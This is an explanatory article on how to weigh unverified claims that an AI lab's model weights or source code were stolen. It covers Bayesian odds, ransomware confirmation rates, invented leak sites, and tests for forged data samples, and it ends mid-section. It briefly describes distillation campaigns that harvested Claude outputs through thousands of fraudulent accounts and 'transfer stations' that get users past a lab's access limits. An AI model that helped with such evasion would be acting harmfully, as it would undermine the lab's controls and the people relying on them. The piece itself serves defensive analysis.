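# How to judge unverified claims that an AI lab's models or code were stolen

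## What a theft claim asserts, and how to weigh it

AI labs, the companies that build large AI models, mostly sell access to their models over the internet and keep the models and the code used to make them private. Sometimes someone claims that some of this private material has been stolen. The claimant may be an anonymous seller on a hacking forum, a reporter with a source, a rival company, a government or the lab itself. Outsiders then have to decide how far to believe the claim, usually without being able to look inside the lab.

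The lab may not know the answer either. Stealing data means copying it out of an organisation's systems without permission, which security specialists call exfiltration. The original stays where it was. SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024 that a skilled intruder could copy a model without altering the file, so nobody would notice.

### Five kinds of "stolen AI"

News reports use "stolen" for at least five different things. The most serious is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Whoever has them can run the model without the lab's monitoring or restrictions. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, a thief would otherwise need only computing power and the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per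 thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves. The thief also avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4.

Source code is the human-readable programs that a lab writes to train, test, serve or use its models. A thief who has the code but not the weights cannot run the model, but can learn the lab's techniques. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, argues that a stolen training recipe is useful only to a group with the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, though a thief without them could still sell it to a group that has them. For such a group, a good technique may be worth more than any single model, since it improves every model the group trains afterwards. The study's example is reinforcement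 learning from human feedback, the method of tuning a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who had stolen it before publication could have made every later language model of their own much more usable.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which copies some of its abilities without taking its weights. Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling somebody else's. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese labs in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026), which put the amount collected at billions of tokens. Defense One reported this under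 the headline *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, likewise wrote of stealing "proprietary capabilities". A reader who skims either could easily think that a model's files had been taken, but the agencies described companies asking a great many questions and training on the answers.

Unauthorised use means running a model without the right to do so, through a stolen key, a resold account or from a country the lab does not serve. The agencies described a grey market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", that get customers past such limits, and Anthropic found one network operating more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Distillation campaigns use these channels, but the same network also carried requests from unrelated customers. Someone who only wants the model's answers gets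 nothing else, and loses access when the lab closes the account.

The last category is stolen passwords. Malware on a customer's own computer can collect saved passwords and session data (the small files that keep a browser logged in). Criminals trade the results as infostealer logs, often presenting them as proof that a company was breached. The buyer can read that customer's conversations and run up the bill, but learns nothing about how the model works. An employee's password is more worrying because it might open a way into the lab. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary of the 2024 RAND study by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists compromised credentials among nine categories of attack that could lead to the weights. Even with an employee's password, a thief would still have to get from that account to the weights.

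These things also differ enormously in size. Apart from the last row, the figures below are rough arithmetic from typical lengths of text.

| What the thief has | Rough size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Users' passwords | 50 megabytes per million entries | About 50 bytes for a web address, username and password |
| Unauthorised use | None of the lab's files; a few kilobytes per answer | A page of plain text is about 3 kilobytes |
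| Source code | 2 megabytes for one large training program; perhaps gigabytes for everything a lab has written | 50,000 lines at 40 bytes each |
| Distilled abilities | 4 gigabytes per billion tokens | About 4 bytes per token of English |
| Weights of a leading model | One to several terabytes | Number of weights × bytes per weight |

The line count for code comes from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who wrote that a custom training pipeline can take tens of thousands of lines. For weights, a public example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released for anyone to download in July 2026. It was then the world's largest model available on those terms, according to Leung (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*. The download was 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The model's technical summary, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists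 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights) stored in a four-bit format. At half a byte each, the weights would fill 1.4 terabytes, and the extra numbers that such formats store alongside them plausibly make up most of the difference. At the more traditional two bytes per weight, the model would fill 5.6 terabytes.

Size is therefore a quick first check. Somebody selling "the weights" of a leading model as a five-gigabyte archive has something else, or the weights of a much smaller model. A leading model's weights also take time to transfer. At a steady gigabit per second, Kimi K3 would take about three and a half hours, while a 2-megabyte training program would take a fiftieth of a second.

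### The questions inside a claim

Suppose a forum seller writes that he has hacked a lab and is selling its model. He is making several claims at once, and the evidence may support some of them and not others.

One question is whether there was an intrusion, meaning either that a stranger broke in or that an employee or business partner misused legitimate access. Infostealer logs can contain thousands of working passwords for a lab's product even if nobody has accessed the lab's own systems.

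Even if someone did break in, they may not have taken what they claim. An intruder gets access to whatever the compromised account or machine could reach, which may be a customer list, a folder of code or an empty test server. People selling stolen data also have a reason to exaggerate what they took.

Another question is whether the material is genuine and current. Files can be invented, or they can be real but come from a public repository or an older breach that someone is reselling. Age matters a good deal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged that some technical innovations give their owner an advantage for only weeks, while others might stay valuable for years.

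Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an intrusion. It may never be settled, even if everyone accepts that the intrusion happened, and whoever is selling the models or code may be a middleman who never broke into anything. In a distillation case, the question of who did it is separate from whether there was an intrusion, because the accuser may name a culprit without alleging that anyone broke into a server.

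Finally, how much a theft matters depends on what was taken and who now has it. Anyone who can pay for the hardware can use stolen weights. Until it finds a buyer, a training recipe is close to harmless in the hands of someone with only a laptop.

Keeping the questions separate also helps when reading a lab's statements. A claim is confirmed when the named victim has acknowledged the intrusion. This establishes that somebody got in, but it may still be as unclear as before who did it, what they took, if anything, and what the consequences are.

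### Updating a belief by the odds

Few of these questions get a clean yes or no, so it helps to hold a degree of belief and move it as evidence arrives. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A probability of 10% means one chance in favour for every nine against, or odds of 1 to 9. University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule*, part of a text on forensic evidence, sets out how new information should change the odds:

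new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. DanielLC, AstraSequi and Ruby, writing on the forum LessWrong, give three steps for using it: convert the starting probability to odds, multiply by the likelihood ratio, and convert the result back to a probability.

In an invented example, a seller claims to have broken into a lab's systems, and an outsider starts by giving the claim a 10% chance of being true. That number would naturally come from the base rate, the share of similar past claims that proved true. The seller then posts a sample, a part of the allegedly stolen material shown as proof. The outsider estimates that 60% of truthful sellers could produce a sample this good, and that 10% of liars could. The likelihood ratio is therefore 60 ÷ 10, or 6. A 10% chance is the same as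 odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying those odds by 6 gives 6 to 9, or 6 chances in 15. The outsider's estimate that the claim is true rises to 40%.

Belief in the claim can fall again if the seller refuses to show more to a respected researcher. If liars refuse twice as often as truthful sellers do, the likelihood ratio is one half. The odds then drop from 6:9 to 3:9, and belief drops from 40% to 25%.

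A ratio of 6 raises belief to only 40% here because the claim started out improbable. Reading "six times as likely if the claim is true" as "six to one that the claim is true" is a mistake, a version of which lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. The numbers are still matters of judgement, and two careful people may choose different ones. According to the University of Dundee text, the rule removes subjectivity from how a probability should be updated, but not from the probabilities people put into it.

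### Ten articles, one forum post

Multiplying the odds works only when each new piece of evidence adds something the earlier pieces did not contain. Suppose ten news sites report the seller's post, and a reader doubles the odds for each article. Ten doublings take the odds from 1:9 to 1,024:9, so the reader is now 99% sure the claim is true, although the only evidence is one anonymous post.

The articles should barely have changed belief in the claim. News sites that merely repeat the post will do so whether or not it is true, so each article has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The 10% already accounts for the post itself, because the base rate is a share of claims of that kind. An article counts for more the more independent work its reporter did, such as finding a second witness or having an expert examine the files. The same caution applies to two security firms commenting on the same sample,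 or two governments relying on the same intelligence report.

People are bad at discounting repeated reports that rest on a single source. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave 240 Americans invented news articles about the Japanese economy. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same set, except that the optimistic articles all cited the same expert. A third read one article on each side. On a 100-point scale, the first group was 15 points more confident in the optimistic view than the third, and the second group was 13 points more confident than the third. The two-point difference was small enough to be chance, although most readers could later identify the experts they had seen.

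Yousif and colleagues tested whether those readers trusted an expert quoted by four journalists because they assumed that journalists check their sources. When they replaced the articles with student essays, whose writers plainly could not have verified anything, the gap shrank to one point, so that assumption does not seem to explain the effect. According to *The Illusion of Consensus*, the effect appeared even in people who had just said that independent sources deserve more belief.

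Repeating a claim from the same source eventually stops making people more confident in it. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people up to ten mock social media posts supporting one side of the debate over genetically modified crops. At first, confidence rose about equally whether the posts cited one expert or several. After that, it kept rising only among people who saw new experts. In the one-expert group it levelled off but didn't fall, so people kept the confidence they had gained from the first few repeats.

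### Why "some intrusion" is more believable than "the weights are gone"

Stealing a lab's weights requires an intrusion in the broad sense, but many intrusions never reach the weights. It is therefore never reasonable to be more confident that the weights were stolen than that an intrusion occurred, and confidence in the theft should normally be much lower.

Labs can also guard weights better than code. RAND observed that the size of the files makes copying them easier to notice or prevent, and that most people who use a model at work don't need to read its weights freely. Code is spread more widely, across developers' own machines, documents and collaboration tools, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues described. An intruder who compromises one engineer's laptop is therefore much more likely to find code there than a terabyte of weights.

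In the invented case, suppose that one intrusion in twenty reaches the weights. Before the sample appeared, the estimated chance of an intrusion was 10%, and the estimated chance of stolen weights was 0.5%. If the sample is source code that intruders could have produced just as easily without getting the weights, it raises the chance of an intrusion to 40% and the chance of stolen weights to 2%. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give an example of the same effect, using a medical condition that affects one person in 15,000. If a patient has a physical sign that is ten times more common among people with the condition, the odds that the patient has it are still about 1 in 1,500.

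A 2% probability is small but not negligible. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. But raising 2% to an even chance would take further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 49. That evidence would have to bear on the weights themselves, such as a record of terabytes leaving the lab's network or a copy of the model running on someone else's machines.

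## How often hackers' claims turn out to be true

The 10% starting point in the invented example was a guess. Good counts of how often forum sellers tell the truth are hard to find, but large ones exist for a related business, ransomware. Ransomware is malicious software that scrambles a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. Many gangs that use it copy the files first. If a victim won't pay, they name the victim on a leak site, a web page where they publish the data or threaten to.

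### Counting confirmed attacks

Comparitech, a company that reviews security products, counted 7,419 ransomware attacks worldwide in 2025 (*Ransomware roundup*, 2026). The targets had confirmed 1,173 of them, or 16%. For the first quarter of 2026, Comparitech counted 2,200 attacks, of which targets had confirmed 193, or 9%. The share was also about 9% in the third quarter, the busiest on record, with 247 of 2,627 attacks confirmed (Coker, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*, 2026).

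Comparitech calls an attack confirmed if the target discloses a ransomware attack, or acknowledges a cyberattack that coincides with a gang's claim. It counts every other claim as unconfirmed, whether the gang made it up or the victim kept quiet, so some of the nine in ten claims that are unconfirmed may be true.

Victims evidently keep quiet about some attacks, and some kinds of victim do so more than others. In 2025, government bodies confirmed 52% of the attacks recorded against them, schools and universities 37%, healthcare providers 30% and businesses 12%. Public bodies probably confirm a larger share because they have more trouble hiding an attack. Gangs are unlikely to be four times as honest about government bodies as about businesses. The government figure was similar in the first half of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Agencies Falling Victim to Ransomware Daily, Warns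 Study* (2026) reported 89 confirmations for 187 attacks, or 48%.

Confirmations also come late. At the end of 2024, Comparitech had confirmed 1,204 of that year's 5,461 attacks, or 22%. A year later, its figures for 2024 had risen to 1,533 of 5,631, or 27%. A gang called PEAR claimed the September 2025 breach of Western Orthopaedics, an American medical practice, but the notices to patients did not appear until Comparitech's round-up for May 2026. The fall from 16% to 9% may therefore be only because the 2026 attacks are more recent.

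Another distortion has the opposite effect and raises the confirmed share. The totals include attacks that no gang claimed, which became known because the victim reported them. These are all confirmed, but they aren't evidence that hackers' claims are true. *The State Of Ransomware September 2025* (2025), by the security vendor BlackFog, found that no group had claimed 47% of that month's 85 publicly disclosed attacks. In Comparitech's list for May 2026, unknown hackers carried out at least six of the 48 confirmed attacks, or about one in eight. If either proportion held for all of 2025, removing the unclaimed attacks would lower the confirmed share from 16% to between 9% and 14%.

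Even the totals vary by source. Comparitech recorded 4,217 attacks in the first half of 2026, while Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) recorded 6,256 "verified" victims over the same months. Flashpoint, which sells threat intelligence, took the victims' names from the gangs' own sites, so "verified" does not necessarily mean that the victims confirmed the attacks.

Even when an attack is confirmed, the hackers' description of it can be false. In May 2026 a gang called Everest claimed to have attacked a Colombian utility, which said the attack had hit its technology supplier. After another gang claimed to have 300 gigabytes of the University of Valencia's data, the university confirmed an intrusion but said the hackers had reached only an obsolete server holding a research group's videos. Claims about the amount of data stolen deserve particular suspicion. Gangs said they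 stole 32.7 petabytes in 2025 (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes), but 95% of that comes from one unconfirmed claim against an American manufacturer.

### What investigators found in the case files

Investigators' files supply some of the information that victims don't make public. *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) studied 354 attacks that victims had reported to the Dutch police and 98 that they had taken to an incident response company, which investigates break-ins. In all 452 cases the criminals had broken in and encrypted files, but it was uncertain whether they had also stolen data, as ransom notes often claimed.

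In about half of the cases, the researchers could not tell, even with hindsight, whether data had been stolen. They thought theft likely in 43% of the police cases (based on 134 of them) and in 53% of the company's 98. They usually relied on log files that recorded the copying, or on the data appearing on a leak site. The study also gives a combined figure of 49.6%, which is hard to reconcile with its other results. If theft was unknown in the other 50.4%, the study would have no cases to classify as attacks without theft, yet it compares ransoms in attacks with and without theft.

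Some of the criminals appear to have bluffed. Meurs and colleagues reproduce four ransom notes in which gangs claimed, without proof, to hold the victim's data. None of the four victims was convinced, and the gangs never published any data from them. The lack of publication is only limited evidence of bluffing, because two of the victims paid anyway to get their files back, and police officers told the researchers that gangs are sometimes choosy about whose data they publish.

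Gangs have a financial reason to bluff. The average opening demand was about €3.0 million where the researchers believed data had been stolen, against €0.5 million where they believed it had not. Part of that gap may come from thieves choosing richer victims. But a victim who can't check a claim of theft may pay more because of it, and making the claim takes the gang almost no effort. When Meurs and colleagues modelled the negotiation as a game with realistic values, they found that criminals would probably claim theft whether or not it had happened.

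### 0APT, the gang with no victims

Unlike the criminals in the investigators' files, a gang called 0APT had apparently not broken into anything. GuidePoint Security's *GRITREP* (2026) dates the gang's appearance to 28 January 2026 and counts more than 200 victims named over the following week.

A long list from an unknown name did not by itself prove fraud. GuidePoint's researchers at first wondered whether an experienced gang had changed its name, which is the usual explanation for such a fast start. The numbers also had a precedent. The Clop gang had claimed as many as 130 victims in 2023 after exploiting flaws in file-transfer software, according to Intel 471 (2026), another security firm.

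The details were odd, though. Many of the company names were generic and matched no business that researchers could find. Some entries were labeled "Payment Verified", although one of the main reasons to pay a gang is to stay off its site. The lists of supposedly stolen files were more than 20 gigabytes in size, when GuidePoint would have expected less than 10 megabytes.

For legal reasons, GuidePoint did not download the data 0APT claimed to have stolen, but it quoted researchers who had watched the traffic. They thought 0APT's server was probably sending a stream of random bits, which looks like a huge encrypted file. The site was hosted on Tor, a slow anonymous network, so an analyst could spend a week downloading the file before realising it was worthless. Intel 471 downloaded parts of the data and found nothing useful, and in several cases found only repeating null bytes (zeros). 0APT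 may have used both random bits and zeros as filler.

0APT's site went offline on 8 February and came back the next day with a shorter, more believable list of claimed victims, at least 15 very large multinationals. By then some real companies had reportedly begun emergency investigations. GuidePoint knew of at least two named firms that had investigated thoroughly and found no intrusion. Some threat intelligence services were still describing 0APT as an emerging and sophisticated gang.

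0APT probably wanted to impress other criminals. Ransomware gangs often recruit affiliates, who carry out attacks with the gang's software and share the ransom. 0APT originally asked would-be affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. A group called Mogilevich used a similar trick in early 2024. It later admitted that it had invented its victims and boasted of cheating would-be partners out of at least $85,000.

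0APT's list would probably have remained very doubtful rather than disproved if the gang had not provoked a rival. On 13 April it deleted its old victims and began leaking data from other gangs, including the newcomer KryBit. According to Halcyon's *0APT vs KryBit* (2026), KryBit took over 0APT's servers the next day and published its access logs, source code and system files. The logs showed that 0APT had invented all of its original victims, which Halcyon put at over 190, and had taken no data from any of them. It had been running the leak site from the memory card of an Android phone. KryBit had a motive to embarrass 0APT, but its leak agreed with what GuidePoint and Intel 471 had concluded two months earlier.

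Comparitech said in its January count that it had removed 0APT from its figures, so its totals do not include everything hackers claimed. Adding back 0APT's roughly 190 invented victims would lower the confirmed share for the first quarter of 2026 only from 9% to 8%. However, a reader who had come across 0APT's claims first would have formed a very different view of how honest hackers are.

### Where the seller is selling

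Someone claiming to have an AI lab's code is more likely to be a seller than a ransomware gang. Group-IB, a security company, has graded such sellers by where they operate. It rates the reliability of Chinese-language dark web marketplaces as close to zero, because buyers and sellers there never deal directly and the listings have no checkable samples. Telegram channels that trade in leaks get nearly the same grade, with a few exceptions, and so do hacktivists, who hack for a political cause. Accounts impersonating a famous hacker get 0%. Group-IB judges sellers on established hacking forums, such as BreachForums, case by case.

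Much of the trouble comes from brokers that Group-IB calls distributors and recollectors, who rarely hack anyone. They republish old leaks, sometimes under a new name and sometimes mixed together. One took a small part of a 2023 leak from an Indian bank, added references to other banks and announced a new breach. In a larger case, a broker assembled more than 1.5 billion lines of user data from passwords that were already public, and many news outlets reported a huge new breach. Some brokers say they are only reposting, but researchers still sometimes credit them with the original attack.

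These grades are the judgement of experienced analysts. Group-IB gives many examples but does not report how many claims in each venue were true or false, so "close to zero" cannot be turned into a percentage. It also sells threat intelligence, which customers need more if they believe that most of what they read elsewhere is wrong. Its examples are more persuasive than its grades, because in many of them its analysts traced the "new" data to a particular older leak.

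Have I Been Pwned is a public website where people can check whether their details have leaked. As *Pwned* (2018) explains, the site labels a breach unverified if it cannot establish its legitimacy "beyond reasonable doubt", but lists it anyway because the personal details may be real. A separate label marks breaches that the site considers fabricated. Counting these labels would not show how often hackers lie overall, because the catalogue covers only data that somebody released. It leaves out sellers who never show any data.

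### Claims about AI companies

Ideally, an outsider would judge a claim against an AI lab by looking at earlier ones, but there are few, and they vary widely. These are some of the best known since 2023.

| Date | Company | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Meta | A forum user posted the weights of LLaMA, a model that Meta had shared only with approved researchers | Genuine |
| January 2024 | Mistral AI | An anonymous account posted the weights of a model called Miqu | Genuine: Mistral's chief executive said a customer's employee had leaked an older model |
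| March 2024 | Google | US prosecutors accused an engineer of copying AI trade secrets | A jury convicted him in January 2026 |
| July 2024 | OpenAI | Press reports said a hacker had got into an internal staff forum in 2023 | OpenAI acknowledged the incident |
| February 2025 | OpenAI | A forum seller offered logins for 20 million accounts | Researchers traced the sample to infostealer logs |
| March 2026 | Mercor | An extortion group claimed terabytes of data, including source code | Mercor acknowledged a security incident, but not the group's account of it |
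| April 2026 | Anthropic | Press reports said outsiders were using Claude Mythos Preview without permission | Anthropic said it was investigating; the reports concerned unauthorised use, not stolen weights |

Mercor recruits specialists to produce training data for AI labs, so a theft from it could expose several labs' methods at once. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected by tampering with LiteLLM, a widely used open-source program for sending requests to AI models. Security researchers attributed the tampering to a group called TeamPCP, but a different group, Lapsus$, advertised Mercor's data. Mercor's statement made some kind of intrusion very likely, but it didn't establish how much data Lapsus$ had or how the group got it.

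Only one of the seven claims, the sale of OpenAI logins, has been discredited. But this list can't be used to estimate how often claims against AI companies are true, because people remember a claim that turned out to be real, while a fake that researchers dismiss within a day may never reach the news.

Well-known cases can greatly overstate how often hackers' claims are true. Suppose hackers make 110 claims, of which 10 are true, and that 80% of the true claims become well known but only 5% of the false ones do. A list of well-known cases would then contain eight true claims and five false ones. About 60% of the claims on the list would be true, compared with 9% of all claims. Thefts that nobody ever discovers would also be missing from the list, but their absence doesn't affect an estimate of how often people who make claims are lying.

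The seven claims also came from very different sources. Prosecutors had to prove their case in court, and whoever posted LLaMA had given everyone the files to examine. Only the claims about the OpenAI logins and the Mercor data came from criminals advertising what they had. One of those claims was misleading and the other was at least partly true. If we start by assuming that every rate of true claims is equally likely, one true claim out of two gives a 95% range of about 9% to 91% for that rate, which is too wide to be much help.

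### Choosing a starting point

An outsider therefore has to use a base rate from some larger group. For an established ransomware gang that says it broke in, the figure for government victims, 52% in 2025, is probably the most informative, because these victims are the least able to stay silent. Removing unclaimed attacks at the same two rates as before lowers it to between 37% and 49%. Since some government victims presumably keep quiet too, 50% seems a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that such a claim is true.

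Ransomware stops a town hall's computers from working, so the town hall knows something has happened. A thief who quietly copies an AI lab's source code may leave nothing for the lab to notice or confirm. Famous companies also attract false claims. Mogilevich admitted that it "took advantage of big names to gain visibility as quickly as possible". An even chance is therefore too high an estimate for an unknown account's claim to have stolen from a leading lab, and 10% or less seems more sensible. That figure isn't based on a good count, and a careful person could defend 5% or 20%.

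All of these figures are for an intrusion of some kind, not for stolen weights.

The next step is to adjust for the claimant's own record. One simple method is to treat the starting figure as a small number of earlier claims and add the claimant's checked claims to them. For example, a starting figure of 10% could count as ten claims, one of them true. If a seller has made five earlier claims that somebody has checked, and four were true, the total becomes five true claims out of 15, and the estimate rises from 10% to 33%. A single checked claim that proved true would raise it only to 18%. Someone who trusted the original 10% more would count it as 20 or 50 claims, and the seller's record would then matter less.

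A hacker's track record should include only claims that somebody has checked. DragonForce claimed 51 attacks in May 2026, and no victim had confirmed any of them when Comparitech published its count, but the claims could still be true. A forum's reputation score shouldn't count either. Group-IB found long-standing members selling old data as new, and noted that a paid "premium" account means very little because scammers can easily afford one. The record should also belong to the person making the claim. A buyer reportedly lost $1,000 to someone posing as the Indonesian hacker Bjorka.

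A hacker's record of true claims is most useful when the new claim resembles the old ones. Twenty confirmed thefts of customer files make a gang's claim of another break-in more believable, but they don't show that it can find a leading model's weights and get a terabyte or more out unnoticed. Hackers with good records can also start lying when they have little left to lose. Desorden, a hacker with a history of real breaches, staged a fake sale while preparing to disappear.

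A record of false claims can also be misleading. Group-IB considers it almost unheard of for someone who has faked a hundred attacks to carry out a real one. After 0APT's 190 made-up claims, the method above would have given its next claim a 0.5% chance of being true. But its claim in April that it had hacked KryBit was true. Halcyon found details of KryBit's administrators, affiliates and ransom negotiations in the leaked files. 0APT's separate post about the Everest gang also mentioned a gang called RansomHouse, but the leak contained none of RansomHouse's data.

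If a claim starts with a 0.5% chance of being true, evidence has to be about 200 times as likely under a true claim as under a false one to raise that chance to 50%. A rival gang's private negotiations could plausibly be evidence that strong, since 0APT would have struggled to invent them or find them elsewhere.

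## The proof a claimant offers: files, screenshots and demonstrations

The strength of any proof depends on how easily the claimant could have produced it without doing what he says he did. KryBit's private negotiations were persuasive by the same test.

How well a piece of proof supports a claim depends on what is being claimed. A working password, for example, is poor evidence that someone has a lab's model, even though it proves he has the password.

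### Screenshots and file lists

Screenshots are usually the weakest proof. Every major browser has tools that let users rewrite the text of a web page on their own screen, so a convincing picture of a lab's "admin panel" takes a few minutes to make. A genuine screenshot can also mislead, because it may show a test server, a page any customer could open, or somebody else's old break-in.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of truthful sellers and 70% of liars could post a convincing screenshot. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so seeing one raises a 10% probability that the claim is true to only about 12.5%.

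Lists of file names are also weak evidence. 0APT's enormous lists described data it never had, and a language model can write a believable list of an AI lab's folders in seconds. A list or screenshot is more useful when it contains a detail that someone else can check, such as the name of an unannounced project, but the people who can check it usually work for the alleged victim.

### Testing a sample of data

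Outsiders can do some checking if they have a sample of the data. Troy Hunt, who runs the breach-checking website Have I Been Pwned, gives an example in *You Can't Trust Hackers, and Other Data Breach Verification Tales*. A seller claimed to have records of more than 12 million customers of JB Hi-Fi, an Australian electronics chain. Hunt was a customer, so he asked for his own record. The seller didn't have it, but sent a few thousand others with names, addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth.

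Hunt ran the email addresses through his site's database. In a new breach, roughly 40% to 80% of the addresses have usually appeared in some earlier breach. This time all of them had, and all were in a 2023 leak from the bookseller Dymocks. The sample contained real Australians' data, but the seller had lied about where it came from. When Hunt confronted him with a comparison of the sample with the Dymocks data, the seller stopped replying, and the listing soon disappeared.

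Hunt's method requires a large collection of old breaches. Allison Nixon, then a researcher at the consulting firm Deloitte, published easier tests in 2014. Dark Reading's *Keep Calm & Verify* lists them, and the right-hand column below adds reasons for caution.

| Test | Sign of a fake | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Search the web for unusual passwords, names or phrases from the sample | They appear in an older leak | Search engines don't cover private forums or paid Telegram channels |
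| Try to register on the site with email addresses or usernames from the sample | The site accepts them as new | Some sites hide whether an account exists |
| Compare the passwords with the site's password rules | Many of them break the rules | Old accounts may predate the rules |
| Check the format of card numbers and which banks issued the cards | An American shop's customers mostly have Dutch cards | The shop may sell abroad |
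| Contact people in the sample | They don't exist, or have never used the service | People forget old accounts, and many won't reply to a stranger |

A sample that passes these tests can still be misleading. Nixon warned, according to Krebs on Security, that her methods can show that a leak is fake, but not whether anyone broke into the company. A forger can pass several of these tests with a "combolist", which he makes by automatically trying passwords from other sites' old leaks on the target site and keeping the ones that work. Because many people reuse passwords, he can collect real, working logins without hacking the company.

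Combolists typically contain only usernames and passwords. A stolen user database normally has many other columns and stores passwords as hashes, which are scrambled versions that are hard to reverse. In October 2014 a hacker claimed to have almost seven million Dropbox logins, and several news outlets repeated the claim. Dropbox replied that the logins had probably come from other services.

In *How to spot a fake online data dump*, Dissent (2014) recommended Nixon's tests but called them "not foolproof" because of combolists. Dissent's website, DataBreaches.net, had a policy of asking the named company about an anonymous hacker's claim before publishing it. Some companies never answered, so the site had to decide for itself whether to publish.

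Language models have made it easier to invent customers with plausible names, addresses and birthdays. Contacting people in the sample still exposes a wholly invented list, because those customers don't exist, but not one that a seller has recycled from an older breach.

### When a real breach looks fake

An outsider can also dismiss a sample too quickly. In August 2026 the extortion group ShinyHunters published data from Carhartt, an American maker of work clothes. Hunt (2026), in *A Cautionary Tale About Data Breach Claims, Verification and Carhartt*, started with 24.9 million different email addresses. Another service had already reported a similar number.

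Hunt, working with an AI agent, found that much of the data was nonsense. Millions of email addresses combined an ordinary name with a gibberish domain. In the files he sampled, customers were about as likely to have been born in Lesotho as in the United States. Their birth years ran from 1924 to 1992, with about 1,100 people in each year, but a real shop would have far more customers of some ages than others.

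Hunt concluded that the breach was almost certainly real, although someone who had seen only the strange records could reasonably have called the whole leak a forgery. Those records came from TPC-DS, a standard set of made-up shop data for testing databases, which Carhartt had apparently stored alongside its real customer records. After Hunt removed the test data and several kinds of duplicates, about 13 million addresses remained. He also considered that ShinyHunters had published nearly 100 breaches and that he had not found one with fabricated data.

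The same problem could easily arise at an AI lab. Labs use large amounts of artificial text for training and testing, so an intruder could take a folder full of made-up conversations. Made-up records count against a claim only if the company would have had no reason to keep them.

The Carhartt leak was good evidence of a break-in, but the 24.9 million figure was off by a factor of nearly two.

### Twenty million OpenAI logins

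On 6 February 2025, a BreachForums member called emirking advertised "over 20 million account access codes" for OpenAI. The phrase describes logins, but it was easy to read as a claim that someone had stolen OpenAI's user database. The seller had joined the forum four weeks earlier, and their only other post offered 50,000 infostealer logs.

The most detailed check was KELA's *No, OpenAI Wasn't Breached* (2025). KELA, a security company that collects stolen logins and sells warnings about them, examined the sample of 30 logins that emirking had posted, all for an OpenAI sign-in address. All 30 were already in KELA's collection of more than a billion records taken by infostealer malware, and they had come from 14 sources. The infections dated from October 2023 to July 2024, so even the newest was more than six months old.

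The logins seemed to belong to real people. KELA found that 23 of the 28 different email addresses in the sample were registered with other services.

The match is very strong evidence that those 30 logins came from infostealer malware. If they had been a random selection from OpenAI's own database, and infostealers had independently stolen the logins of one in ten OpenAI users, the chance that all 30 would be in KELA's collection would be one in 10^30. The passwords were also readable, as they are when malware copies them from a browser, whereas a company's database would normally hold hashes.

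The sample is weaker evidence about the rest of the 20 million logins. Even a random sample of 30 could not have ruled out a small theft mixed in with many old passwords. If 10% of the full list had come from OpenAI's servers, a random sample of 30 would have included none of those logins about 4% of the time. If 1% had, or 200,000 logins, it would have included none of them 74% of the time.

The seller, emirking, chose which logins to show, so the sample was not random. That probably makes the result stronger evidence against a breach, because a seller with logins taken straight from OpenAI would have had good reason to include some, since they would have sold for more. But he may have pasted 30 lines from a file without looking at them.

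The sample also does not show that there were 20 million logins, since someone with only 30 could have posted the same ones. KELA had collected a little over three million OpenAI logins during 2024, so emirking would have needed more than six times as many. A list built up over several years and full of duplicates could conceivably be that large, but nobody outside saw the full list.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Finds No Evidence of Breach* quoted a company spokesperson who had seen no evidence "to date" connecting the logins to a compromise of OpenAI's systems. The forum post disappeared. KELA has a commercial reason to draw attention to infostealers, but other firms hold similar collections and could have contradicted it. KELA was also fairly careful, concluding that most of the logins on offer had not come from a breach of OpenAI.

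The sample therefore supports the claim that someone had genuine logins belonging to about 30 OpenAI customers, which malware had taken from the customers' own computers. It has almost no bearing on whether somebody else had broken into OpenAI.

### What makes a code sample convincing

Source code is harder for an outsider to check than a list of customers, because there is no one to call. AI has also made code much easier to fake. A forger used to have to write thousands of lines or copy them from public projects, where a search would find them. Now a coding model can write a whole training system, with comments, tests and plausible bugs, that won't turn up in a search. Even if the code runs, that isn't much evidence of theft, because generated code may run and so do many published training programs.

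Some features of a sample are still difficult to fake, though they are seldom the ones that make it look impressive.

Most software companies keep their code in Git, a system that stores every change as a "commit" with an author, a date and a short message. Git calculates an identifier for each commit from the commit's contents and the identifier of the previous commit, so altering an old commit changes every later identifier.

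Version control stops people from altering a repository's commit history unnoticed, but a forger can still build a false history from nothing. Whoever makes a commit can set its author and date to any text. An AI agent can fill a false history with years of bug fixes under the names of real employees, so a consistent history mainly rules out forgers who made little effort.

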